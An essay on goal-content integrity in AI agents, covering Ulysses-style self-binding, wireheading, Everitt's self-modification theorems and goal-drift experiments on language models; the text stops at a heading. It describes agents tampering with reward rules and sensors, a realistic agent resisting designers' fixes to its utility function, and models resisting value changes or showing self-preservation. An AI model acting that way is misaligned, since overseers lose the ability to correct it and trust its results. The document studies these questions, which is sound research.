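# Goal-content integrity and whether rational agents need external self-binding

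## Goals, rewards and self-binding

Goal-content integrity is the tendency of a capable agent to preserve its final goals, because a future self with different goals would not work toward its current ones. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which builds on earlier papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, lists it among the aims that almost any intelligent agent would have reason to adopt, whatever its final goals. If this is right, a rational agent might seem to need no outside help in staying true to its goals.

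A hypothetical digital mind works on an open problem in biology and cares about the answer for its own sake. Like many learning systems, it has a reward signal, a number that rises when its work goes well and that strengthens whatever behaviour came just before. The mind can reach the control that sets this number, so it could turn the signal up to the maximum, leave it there and do no more research. It does not want to do this today, because a high number would not solve the problem. But it will have access to the control for years, and it knows that the signal shapes what it does. It can trust itself and leave the control as it is, or it can ask its engineers to lock the control so that no later decision of its own will open it.

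The mind has to choose now whether to ask for a lock, while it still wants to do research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop. Once the mind has tried the control, it may no longer see any reason to ask for a lock.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Book 12 of Homer's *The Odyssey*, Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) is in much the same position. He must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can listen but can't go to the Sirens. He also orders the crew to add more ropes if he begs to be released. When he hears the song, he longs to stay and signals to the men to untie him, but two of them tie him tighter. The crew free him once the ship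 is out of earshot.

In the story of Ulysses, the lock is the rope together with the crew who refuse to untie him. The rope alone would not have been enough, because a captain can order his men to untie him. The wax keeps the rowers from hearing the song but does not restrain Ulysses. For the digital mind, a lock is a restraint that limits changes to its reward machinery (the part that produces the reward signal) and that the mind cannot remove by deciding to.

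In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him up or the one who later orders them to release him. Homer's crew had some help because Ulysses had told them in advance that he would plead and what to do about it, so his pleading gave them no new reason to let him go.

Later in the same book, the crew face a temptation with only an oath to restrain them. Before they land on the island of the sun god Helios, Ulysses makes them swear not to kill the god's cattle. Contrary winds then hold them there for a month. They keep the oath while the grain and wine last, but once these run out, Eurylochus, who had tightened Ulysses' ropes, persuades the others that drowning is better than starving, and they slaughter the best of the herd. The comparison with the Sirens is imperfect, because hunger changed the crew's situation, while the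 song changed what Ulysses wanted. Still, the oath, unlike the rope, worked only as long as the people it bound chose to comply.

### Goals and utilities

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The digital mind's final goal is to find the answer to its problem, and it wants more computing time only because that would help. Bostrom deliberately picks odd examples of final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, because he holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His claim about goal-content integrity covers only final goals. An intelligent agent often drops instrumental goals, as the mind does when it abandons a failed line of experiment.

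People also have final goals that they would rather not have. A smoker may want a cigarette for its own sake but, on reflection, wish the craving were gone. An endorsed goal is a final goal that the agent still supports when it reflects on what it wants. This smoker may endorse the goal of staying healthy but does not endorse smoking.

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome always gets a higher number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose that you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out by how much, imagine a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Say this happens at a chance of 3/4. If Amsterdam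 has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. That figure is also the expected utility of the lottery, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Rescaling a traveller's utilities so that Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 puts Bangkok at 4 but leaves the traveller's preferences unchanged. Bigger numbers don't give anyone more of what they want. A reward signal, by contrast, is an actual quantity inside a machine or a brain, and a mind with the right access can increase it. Utility and reward are easy to confuse because an engineer may well build an agent whose utility equals the last reward it received.

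Many agents also discount, giving less weight to utility that comes later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses the usual formula, in which a utility of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower γ means a stronger preference for the near term. With γ = 0.9, a discovery worth 1 today counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. An agent that gets utility 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

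### Rewards and wireheading

Wireheading means raising one's own reward signal directly, without doing what the signal is meant to track. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected their food.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a simple version of wireheading in two small language models. Each model did a task, such as summarising a news article in one sentence, and then graded its own answer. In one condition, that grade was the reward used to train the model. On the summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward instead, accuracy was about 0.20. In another condition, the model graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward. Grades for summaries still exceeded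 accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so a large part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Training strengthened whatever raised the reward, including giving high grades, so nothing in this experiment resembles the digital mind's decision.

Africa and Ting also prove that an agent which maximises its observed reward will tamper whenever it can. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, tampering is always possible and always yields 1, and honest work yields at most r < 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that tampers at every step collects a total of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then always tampers collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r for any γ.

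*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of learning agents, includes a small grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on it can replace all its later rewards with the largest number feasible in the program, roughly 10^16. The accompanying text describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward-maximising agent to do. The digital mind in the opening case is trained by reward, but it wants the answer to its problem, and that goal gives it no reason to touch the control.

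### Changing the goal, the signal or the senses

An agent with access to its own workings can change its goals, its training signal, or its sensor readings. These are easy to confuse because each can give the agent a perfect score even though it hasn't done the task.

Everitt and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that changes what it wants. A generally intelligent program plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. It uses the command to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation. The program then counts every outcome as perfect, including lost games, and its only remaining concern is to keep anyone from changing the function back.

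*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) distinguishes an inner reward from the reward that the agent observes. In chess, a judge might issue an inner reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the number its reward sensor reports. If it alters the sensor to always report 1, it receives 1 even when it loses and the judge issues −1.

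Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use one toy world to show how an agent can tamper with either the rule that computes its reward or the information that rule receives. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its designers want diamonds in a goal area. In one version, the agent can walk onto tiles that set the reward for each object. An agent that maximises its reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. In another version, the agent cannot change the rule but can tamper with its camera. It covers the camera's view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, where the rule counts diamonds that do not exist. Similarly, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived without moving.

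Writers use the word "wireheading" differently. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues reserved it for agents that subvert the evidence or reward coming from outside, so they did not apply it to the chess program that rewrites its goal. Africa and Ting treat it as a special case of reward hacking, the broader practice of exploiting flaws in a reward. Here it means tampering with the reward signal, or with sensors whose false readings feed the reward. Wireheading is distinct from a change in goals, but it may cause one. A reward signal strengthens the behaviour that precedes it, so a mind that turns up its signal may end up with goals it never decided to adopt. The digital mind therefore cannot rule out a later change in its goals just by checking that it still cares about biology today.

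### Resolve and locks

A lock on the reward control is a way for an agent to protect its goals. Ulysses accepts the ropes because he wants to get home, and an agent with a strong interest in keeping its goals could be the first to ask for a lock. Whether it needs one depends on whether it could get the same protection by resolve alone, that is, by deciding today to leave the control untouched and then doing so. *Ulysses' will* (Paglieri, 2012) classes the use of external constraints on one's own future behaviour as a proper form of self-control but not of willpower.

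Resolve would be worth having because external self-binding has drawbacks. In the version of the story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses, Ulysses can reach home after the humiliation of being tied to the mast, stay on the Sirens' island for good, or sail past untied and reach home with his dignity. He prefers the last outcome but chooses the mast because he predicts that he would stay if he were untied when he heard the Sirens. Some philosophers defend resolute choice, on which an agent can carry out an earlier plan because it adopted that plan, even when it now prefers something else. An agent capable of that could get the best outcome without being tied up.

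### What "ideally rational" means

Whether a rational agent needs external self-binding depends heavily on what "rational" means. Here, an ideally rational agent has consistent preferences, updates its beliefs correctly, and never fails to do what it judges best.

Consistent preferences must be transitive, so an agent that prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. The usual defence of this requirement is the money pump. Suppose an agent has the first two preferences but prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. It ends up with A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

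Correct updating means conditionalisation. If the digital mind believed yesterday that a hypothesis would be 80 per cent likely given a positive test, and it now sees a positive test and learns nothing else, it should be 80 per cent confident in the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Brian Skyrms showed that an agent which reasons backwards from its later choices, but plans to update in some other way, will accept a sure loss in some specially built sequences of decisions.

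The last condition rules out weakness of will, in which an agent judges one act best and does another.

This is a thin notion of rationality. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) contrasts the thin theory with a broad one that also covers whether the beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that an agent can be rational in the thin sense but not in the broad one. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds suffering that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and so rational in the thin sense. An agent that wants only a high reward signal could be rational in the same sense.

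Jon Elster, who made the Sirens a standard example in the study of rational choice, treated tying oneself to the mast as a model of imperfect rationality (O'Leary 1987, *The odyssey of Jon Elster*). On that view, the ropes guard against a weak will, and an ideally rational Ulysses would not need them. But the song may instead change his preferences, so that he now judges it best to stay and acts on that judgement without any weakness of will. Verbeek (2007) reports that Elster would have a rational agent handle this case too as if it were foreseen weakness of will, and use a commitment device. For Elster, preferring one option to another just means choosing it when offered both, so no one can choose against their own preference.

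The conditions for ideal rationality do not forbid preference changes that come from outside the agent's reasoning. Conditionalisation governs what an agent believes, and transitivity governs how its preferences fit together at one time. If the reward machinery can alter what the digital mind wants, the mind may be just as rational when it opens the control tomorrow as it is when it worries about it today.

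## Why an agent that looks ahead keeps its goals

What an agent achieves depends partly on what it does later. Whether the digital mind solves its problem depends largely on the experiments it runs over the coming years, and those depend on what it wants at the time. The mind can foresee this, so it has a reason today to prevent changes to its final goal.

An agent that looks ahead keeps its goals for purely instrumental reasons and need not feel attached to them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower might resist. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but we would not say they have a drive to file them.

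### From self-improvement to fixed goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on that paper, gives a short version of the argument, starting with self-improvement. A system that can edit its own software may find a way to learn faster, and it will benefit from that edit for as long as it runs. But an edit that subtly shifts its goals may make it behave badly, by its current standards, for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything.

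Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted before, which is worse than merely failing to achieve it. A system that aims to maximise its present utility function should therefore protect that function. It also has reason to state its goals clearly, because its programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. Later versions of the system will make their own edits, and those edits can serve the present goals only if the later versions know what those goals are.

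Bostrom thinks that software's reason to keep its goals is in a sense more fundamental than its reason to survive. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, so the survival of one particular copy may not matter to it. If the engineers shut down the digital mind and start an exact duplicate, the research continues, and little has been lost by the mind's own standards. If they leave the mind running but give it a different goal, the research ends.

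Both writers allow exceptions. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Omohundro gives a stranger example, in which an agent's utility is the total time that the utility function stored in its memory equals zero. The best way for the agent to maximise its utility is to overwrite the stored function with zero. An agent may also delete part of its utility function to save memory, if that part takes up a lot of space and will probably never affect a decision. And it may adopt a new goal because of how others will respond. An agent that visibly comes to value keeping its promises can make deals that others would have thought too risky before, and one that visibly comes to value revenge may deter attacks.

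In all these cases the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change. The exceptions therefore fit the argument if it is read as a claim about how an agent chooses its future goals, not as a prediction that they will never change. Human behaviour is harder to fit to the argument. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake. At the time of the decision, this person does not particularly value the future child or even like children. Such a person might want to become someone who cares in that way, or might want the experience of being a parent and accept the new goal as part of it. Bostrom also suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what their goals are.

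The argument assumes that the agent judges its future by the goals it has now. If it judged each future moment by the goals it would have then, a change of goals might look like an improvement. Anyone who formalizes the argument mathematically has to state this assumption.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. One of its routines deals with the outside world, while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility function and whatever is known about the environment. The machine makes a rewrite only after it has proved a statement of this form:

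utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing with the present code

The machine calculates both sides with its present utility function. The same rule applies when the rewrite would change the utility function, so the machine can adopt a new function only if it can prove that doing so is better according to the old one. For instance, a machine short of computing time might adopt a simpler function if it could prove that the time saved would lead to more of what the old function measures.

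Schmidhuber argues that the machine will not rush into a mediocre rewrite and miss a better one. The present code would go on searching if it were kept, so the value of keeping it already includes the value of any better rewrite that the search would find later. So the machine switches only if it can prove that switching now is better than waiting. The proof also takes into account all the further rewrites that the new code would make. The drawback is that the machine passes over every improvement it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time.

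Keeping a utility function can still lead to a bad outcome if the function is poor. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which an agent maximises reward by activating a pleasure centre repeatedly, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine in that environment might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, to speed this up, while still following its original utility function.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, asked whether an agent designed not to deceive its own senses might edit its utility function to make it do so. Hibbard describes the agent by its policy, the rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. A self-modifying policy picks both the next action and the policy to use afterwards. The agent calculates the value of each pair using its present utility function and chooses the pair with the highest value.

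Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that this agent always picks its own policy again. Its assumptions are that the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. If the agent strictly preferred to switch to a rival policy, the rival would have to do better than the present policy after at least one possible next observation. It would therefore have to choose a better pair of action and successor there. But the present policy already chooses the best available pair in every situation, so no such rival exists.

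The assumption about the environment matters a great deal for the digital mind, because the reward signal can alter the mind's program without the mind's choice. Proposition 4 does not rule out such changes.

### Three ways to score the future

Everitt and colleagues analysed self-modification more fully in their 2016 paper. In the standard model of an agent, an action affects only the world. They added a second part to every action. In one version of their model, the action at step t is a pair (ǎ, π′), where ǎ is something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and π′ is the policy it will use at the next step. In the other version, the action is (ǎ, u′), where u′ is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. From then on, it does whatever is best by u′. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks its present policy or utility function again.

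Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate what an agent can do to itself by letting it make any edit at any time. If an agent with that much freedom leaves its goals intact, an agent with fewer opportunities will too. The utility functions in their model score only what the agent does in the world and what it observes, so there is no penalty for editing. A penalty could deter useful edits, such as one that lets the agent compute faster but leaves its behaviour essentially the same.

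They then compared three ways for such an agent to add up its expected future utility:

- A *hedonistic agent* scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant agent* uses its present utility function throughout but predicts its later actions as if its edits would not affect them.
- A *realistic agent* also uses its present utility function throughout, and it predicts its later actions from the policy that its edits will really give it.

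The chess program from the previous section can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether this is better than keeping its goal depends on which utility function measures the result. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant utility of x per step is worth 10x in total. If the program keeps its goal, it plays well and earns 0.6 a step, which is worth 6. If it rewrites its utility function, it has no reason to prefer one move over another, so it plays badly. It then earns 0.1 a step by the old function, which is worth 1, but 1 a step by the new function, which is worth 10.

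| Agent | Utility function it uses | Play it expects after the rewrite | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each step | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | As good as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Bad | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself, the realistic agent refuses, and the ignorant agent has no preference. The agents' patience doesn't affect these choices, because a different discount factor would multiply all six totals by the same amount.

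### What Everitt and colleagues proved

Theorem 14 in the 2016 paper shows that rewriting its own utility function is an optimal choice for every hedonistic agent. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving 1 at every step. A policy that always installs the constant utility function 1 reaches this maximum, whatever the agent does in the world.

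The hedonistic agent would rewrite itself even if it foresaw every lost game, because its future utility function will give a lost game the same perfect score as a won one. In the basic definition, the agent overlooks how its edits affect its later actions, but Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds when it takes that effect into account. Its behavior after the rewrite is hard to predict. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it difficult to stop. It might equally not mind being switched off.

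Theorem 15 shows that self-modification makes no difference to the value the ignorant agent calculates. The agent predicts its later actions from its current policy, so if two policies differ only in the successors they choose at one step, it expects the same future from both and values them equally. It therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. Everitt and colleagues include among their examples of self-modification a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would take a dented wheel into account, but it would not expect the damaged computer to drive any differently.

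Theorem 16 supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function, it will still choose actions that are optimal by that function at every later step, however often it has edited itself.

The proof is by induction. The agent's first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent still chooses optimally at some later step and considers switching to a policy that would act suboptimally after one particular observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so this lapse lowers the expected value of switching. The new policy cannot make up the loss after other observations, because there it can at best equal an optimal policy. Switching is therefore strictly worse than continuing with an optimal policy, so the agent will not do it. The policy it chooses must then be optimal at the next step, and the same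 reasoning applies from there.

Theorem 16 goes further than Hibbard's result because it doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's agent edits itself only for a strict improvement, so it does nothing when editing and not editing are equally good. Under that convention, the result would hold even for an ignorant agent, which values editing and not editing equally and so has an optimal policy that never edits itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties at random. Such an agent may still edit itself, but only in ways that do no harm by its original utility function. This makes the theorem more useful for safety, because Hibbard's result shows only that a safe optimal policy exists.

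Theorem 16 holds only for the actions that the agent actually takes. A realistic chess program could adopt a policy that would play terribly after an opening it never uses. This doesn't hurt its results, because its own choices never lead to those positions. But if an engineer forced that opening on it, the theorem would no longer guarantee good play.

An agent's goals are safe from its own edits only if it foresees the effects of those edits and judges them by its present goals. The digital mind meets both conditions when it considers a plain rewrite of its goal, because it can see that it would stop doing research, and it cares about the research now.

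Foresight is harder when the change is less obvious. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each edit will do to it, and they leave learning about such effects to later work. The digital mind might turn up its reward signal for an afternoon without recognising this as an edit to its goals. Under the theorem, the agent also preserves whatever utility function it has. The chess program's original function equals the reward it receives, so a realistic version that refused to rewrite the function might still tamper with the program that issues the reward. If the designers had made a mistake in the function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to fix it.

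The theorems show that intelligence alone does not produce goal-content integrity. Two agents could predict and plan equally well, yet one would protect its goal while the other erased it at the first opportunity. The theorems do not show that a hedonistic agent makes any error, since it does what it judges best by its own standard, and some would deny that abandoning a goal is irrational at all.

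### Goal drift in language models

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how well four language models keep to a goal over long tasks. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI. Each model managed a portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start, told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals, so money put towards one could not go towards the other.

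The drift score compares each run with a baseline run in which nothing pushes the model off course. If a model puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

In one test, the models traded for 30 simulated quarters while they received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but did not directly order a change. When the system prompt told the models to maximise profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When it told them to minimise emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the model to pursue its one goal and completely ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

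That prompt was not enough in a harder test, in which the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In the hardest conditions, though, it failed to sell a few of the stocks it had bought earlier. Across the models, failing to sell old holdings accounted for more of the drift than making new purchases.

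To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply on almost every measure, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. Next they restored the ordinary messages sent to the model but replaced its past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers treat it as only suggestive.

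*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with GPT-4o mini and newer models from 2025. It measured the share of money in the wrong stocks at each step, so a model could return to a score of zero by correcting itself. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero.

Most of the models did worse when they took over from a weaker model. The researchers let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then handed the run and its full record to a newer model for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reason at length before answering resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a version that combined a takeover with a 32-step change of goals, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift.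 Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited.

The setting also matters. In a second simulation, models ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. They were told to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them towards treating the sickest first. When newer models took over a drifting run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift that it did not correct. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

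In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, which looks like goal preservation. They may not have noticed the change, or they may have chosen to continue, and the researchers do not decide between the two. But the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched to the new goal. Habit is the more likely explanation for the standard version's behaviour, because if it had been looking ahead to defend its goal, one would expect extra reasoning to strengthen that defence.

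None of these experiments tests Theorem 16 directly. The theorem is about edits that an agent chooses after weighing the consequences, but these models drifted because of the text in their context.

### Models that protect trained values

A goal given in a prompt may also be a poor test of goal-content integrity, because a model that drops it might be acting on something it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues found that messages urging a model to change course worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. An email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds swayed the models more than a blunt demand did. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from models following their trained values over their instructions.

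There is less evidence on whether models protect those values. Arike and colleagues, who studied only prompted goals, cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to. This is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the models were responding to a possible change in their future goals. A model could behave this way because it foresaw the effects of the change and judged them by its present values, as a realistic agent would, or because it was reproducing a pattern from its training data.

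Survival raises a similar difficulty. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses work by three research groups on models whose behaviour looks like self-preservation. It attributes the behaviour to the combination of a goal, an environment and the available actions, an explanation that doesn't require an inner will to survive. Researchers at Palisade, an AI safety organisation, suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks may be part of the cause, because it can reward a model for working around obstacles even when that means ignoring some of its instructions. A model trained this way might resist a change to its values simply because the change would keep it from finishing a task.

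## Whether giving up a goal is irrational

A realistic agent protects its goals because it judges the whole future by its current goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require any agent to protect its goals. If they are right, the digital mind could refuse the lock and let its interest in biology lapse without making a mistake.

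### Means-rationality and ends-rationality

The argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality and ends-rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* defines instrumental rationality. Someone who wants to catch an early train but doesn't set an alarm falls short of it. Ends-rationality is choosing the ends themselves on the basis of reasons, and a traveler who asks whether the trip is worth making is exercising it.

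Omohundro and Bostrom can rely only on means-rationality. They want their conclusion to hold for agents with almost any final goal, such as counting grains of sand, and an agent that chose its ends for good reasons might well stop counting sand. They also cannot appeal to morality or well-being, because an artificial agent may have no moral beliefs and no well-being. These considerations give only some agents a reason to keep their goals. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he believed that killing is wrong, and a person who gives up a goal that made her happy may be worse off.

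### A goal that lapses overnight

Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves this goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all day without pressing the button and wakes up with no interest in the wall.

On the first day, Marian has the goal of painting the wall and works towards it. On the second day she does no painting, but she no longer has that goal, and nobody has to take the means to a goal they don't have. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she is never means-irrational. They call this the timing problem, since an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it still has.

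They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so it would usually be rational for Marian to press the button. They deny only that rationality requires her to press it, and they don't predict what agents will do. A hedonistic agent rewrites its goals because doing so gives it a perfect score, but Marian gains nothing by losing hers.

The timing problem arises even for agents that look far ahead. Suppose a paperclip maker can choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also switches its goal to baking cakes. If it looks only one step ahead, it will see no difference between them, but looking two steps ahead will show it that it would stop making paperclips after the switch. Marian looks far enough ahead to know that the wall will stay unfinished, and Southan, Ward and Semler still hold that she may leave the button alone.

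### The delay objection

Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants to paint the wall then, and she knows that she won't finish it unless she presses, so she is failing to take a necessary means to her goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means it needs. Marian would be irrational, for example, if she threw away her only brush on the first evening while still planning to paint the next day. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian lacks a brush, she fails at something she is still trying to do, but if she gives up the goal, she leaves the wall unfinished only after she has stopped wanting to finish it, so she never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the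 time.

This reply wrongly ties means-irrationality to failing to achieve a goal. Marian is means-irrational if she doesn't take the means she believes necessary while she has the goal, and on the first day she doesn't take them. If she paints carefully for two days and a storm washes the paint off, she has failed without being irrational. If she does nothing and a neighbour happens to paint the wall blue, she gets what she wanted but was still irrational.

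The reply also seems to cover cases it shouldn't. Suppose a woman wants her house to go to a hospital after her death but never signs a will. By the time the house goes to someone else, she is dead and has no goals, so she too never fails to achieve a goal while she has it. It would be odd to conclude that she didn't need to sign a will. Southan, Ward and Semler could limit their exception to goals an agent abandons, but they would then have to explain why abandoning a goal differs from dying with one.

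Their argument is harder to answer when an agent gives up its goal immediately. Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires of someone who has a goal. On the narrow-scope view, the person must take the necessary means. On the wide-scope view, they must either take the means or give up the goal, and rationality doesn't favour either option. If Marian had given up her goal on the first morning, she would not have been irrational on the wide-scope view. But she keeps it all day and decides, while she still has it, not to do what it requires, so she violates the requirement on both views. The digital mind is in much the same position. If it leaves the control open, its goal may change months from now, but it has to decide about the lock today, while it still wants the answer.

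### What it means to have a goal

Much of this disagreement is about what a goal is. Southan, Ward and Semler take a final goal to be any end an agent intends to bring about for its own sake. An agent could have such a goal and not care whether it is achieved once the agent no longer has it. Their critics think of a goal as something closer to a desire about the world. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, today she prefers a future with a blue wall to one without, even if she won't care by then.

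Work on AI often defines a goal more strictly, as a utility function that the agent always tries to maximise. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes this definition in a commentary on the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. The definition almost directly implies that an agent with enough foresight will preserve its goals.

The difference is easier to see in formulas. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_0 the agent's values at the start, and V_t its values at time t. E stands for the expected value. One agent maximises

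E[Σ V_0(s_t)]

and so scores all later states by its first values. Another maximises

E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

and so scores each state by the values it holds then. Apart from discounting, these are the realistic and the hedonistic agent.

Suppose Marian's values give 1 to each day that starts with the wall fully blue, and she looks ten days ahead. If she presses the button, she finishes the wall on day 2 and scores 1 on each of days 3 to 10. Her values never change, so the total is 8 on either formula. If she doesn't press it, she wakes up on day 2 wanting only to sit in the garden, and her new values give 1 to each day she does so. This future is worth 0 by V_0 but 9 by V_t, which scores day 1 as 0 and each of the other nine days as 1. So a V_0 agent presses the button and a V_t agent doesn't.

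Only the V_0 agent has a general reason to preserve its goals. The V_t agent's choice depends on which values would be easiest to satisfy. If Marian were going to wake up wanting to climb a mountain that she couldn't reach within ten days, leaving the button alone would be worth 0 by V_t as well, and she would press it.

Southan, Ward and Semler don't assume that an agent uses either formula. Suppose that on Monday night Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She then drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. That is one failure if we judge it by the goal she had on Monday. They count none, because she no longer has that goal on Tuesday. They would also count none if she had kept the goal and eaten the cake, so avoiding failure gives her no reason to prefer either choice.

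Means-rationality does not settle whether an agent should count what happens after it has lost its goal, and to that extent the timing problem succeeds. Goal-content integrity also requires the assumption that the agent cares now about what happens then. Many human goals involve this kind of concern, as the practice of making wills shows. The digital mind's goal does too, since it wants someone to solve the problem whether or not it will still be interested.

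One could also argue that developers are likely to build V_0 agents, because a V_t agent that could rewrite its own values would soon be of little use to anyone. This is plausible, but it only covers what people will build, and Omohundro and Bostrom wanted an argument that covered capable agents in general.

### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

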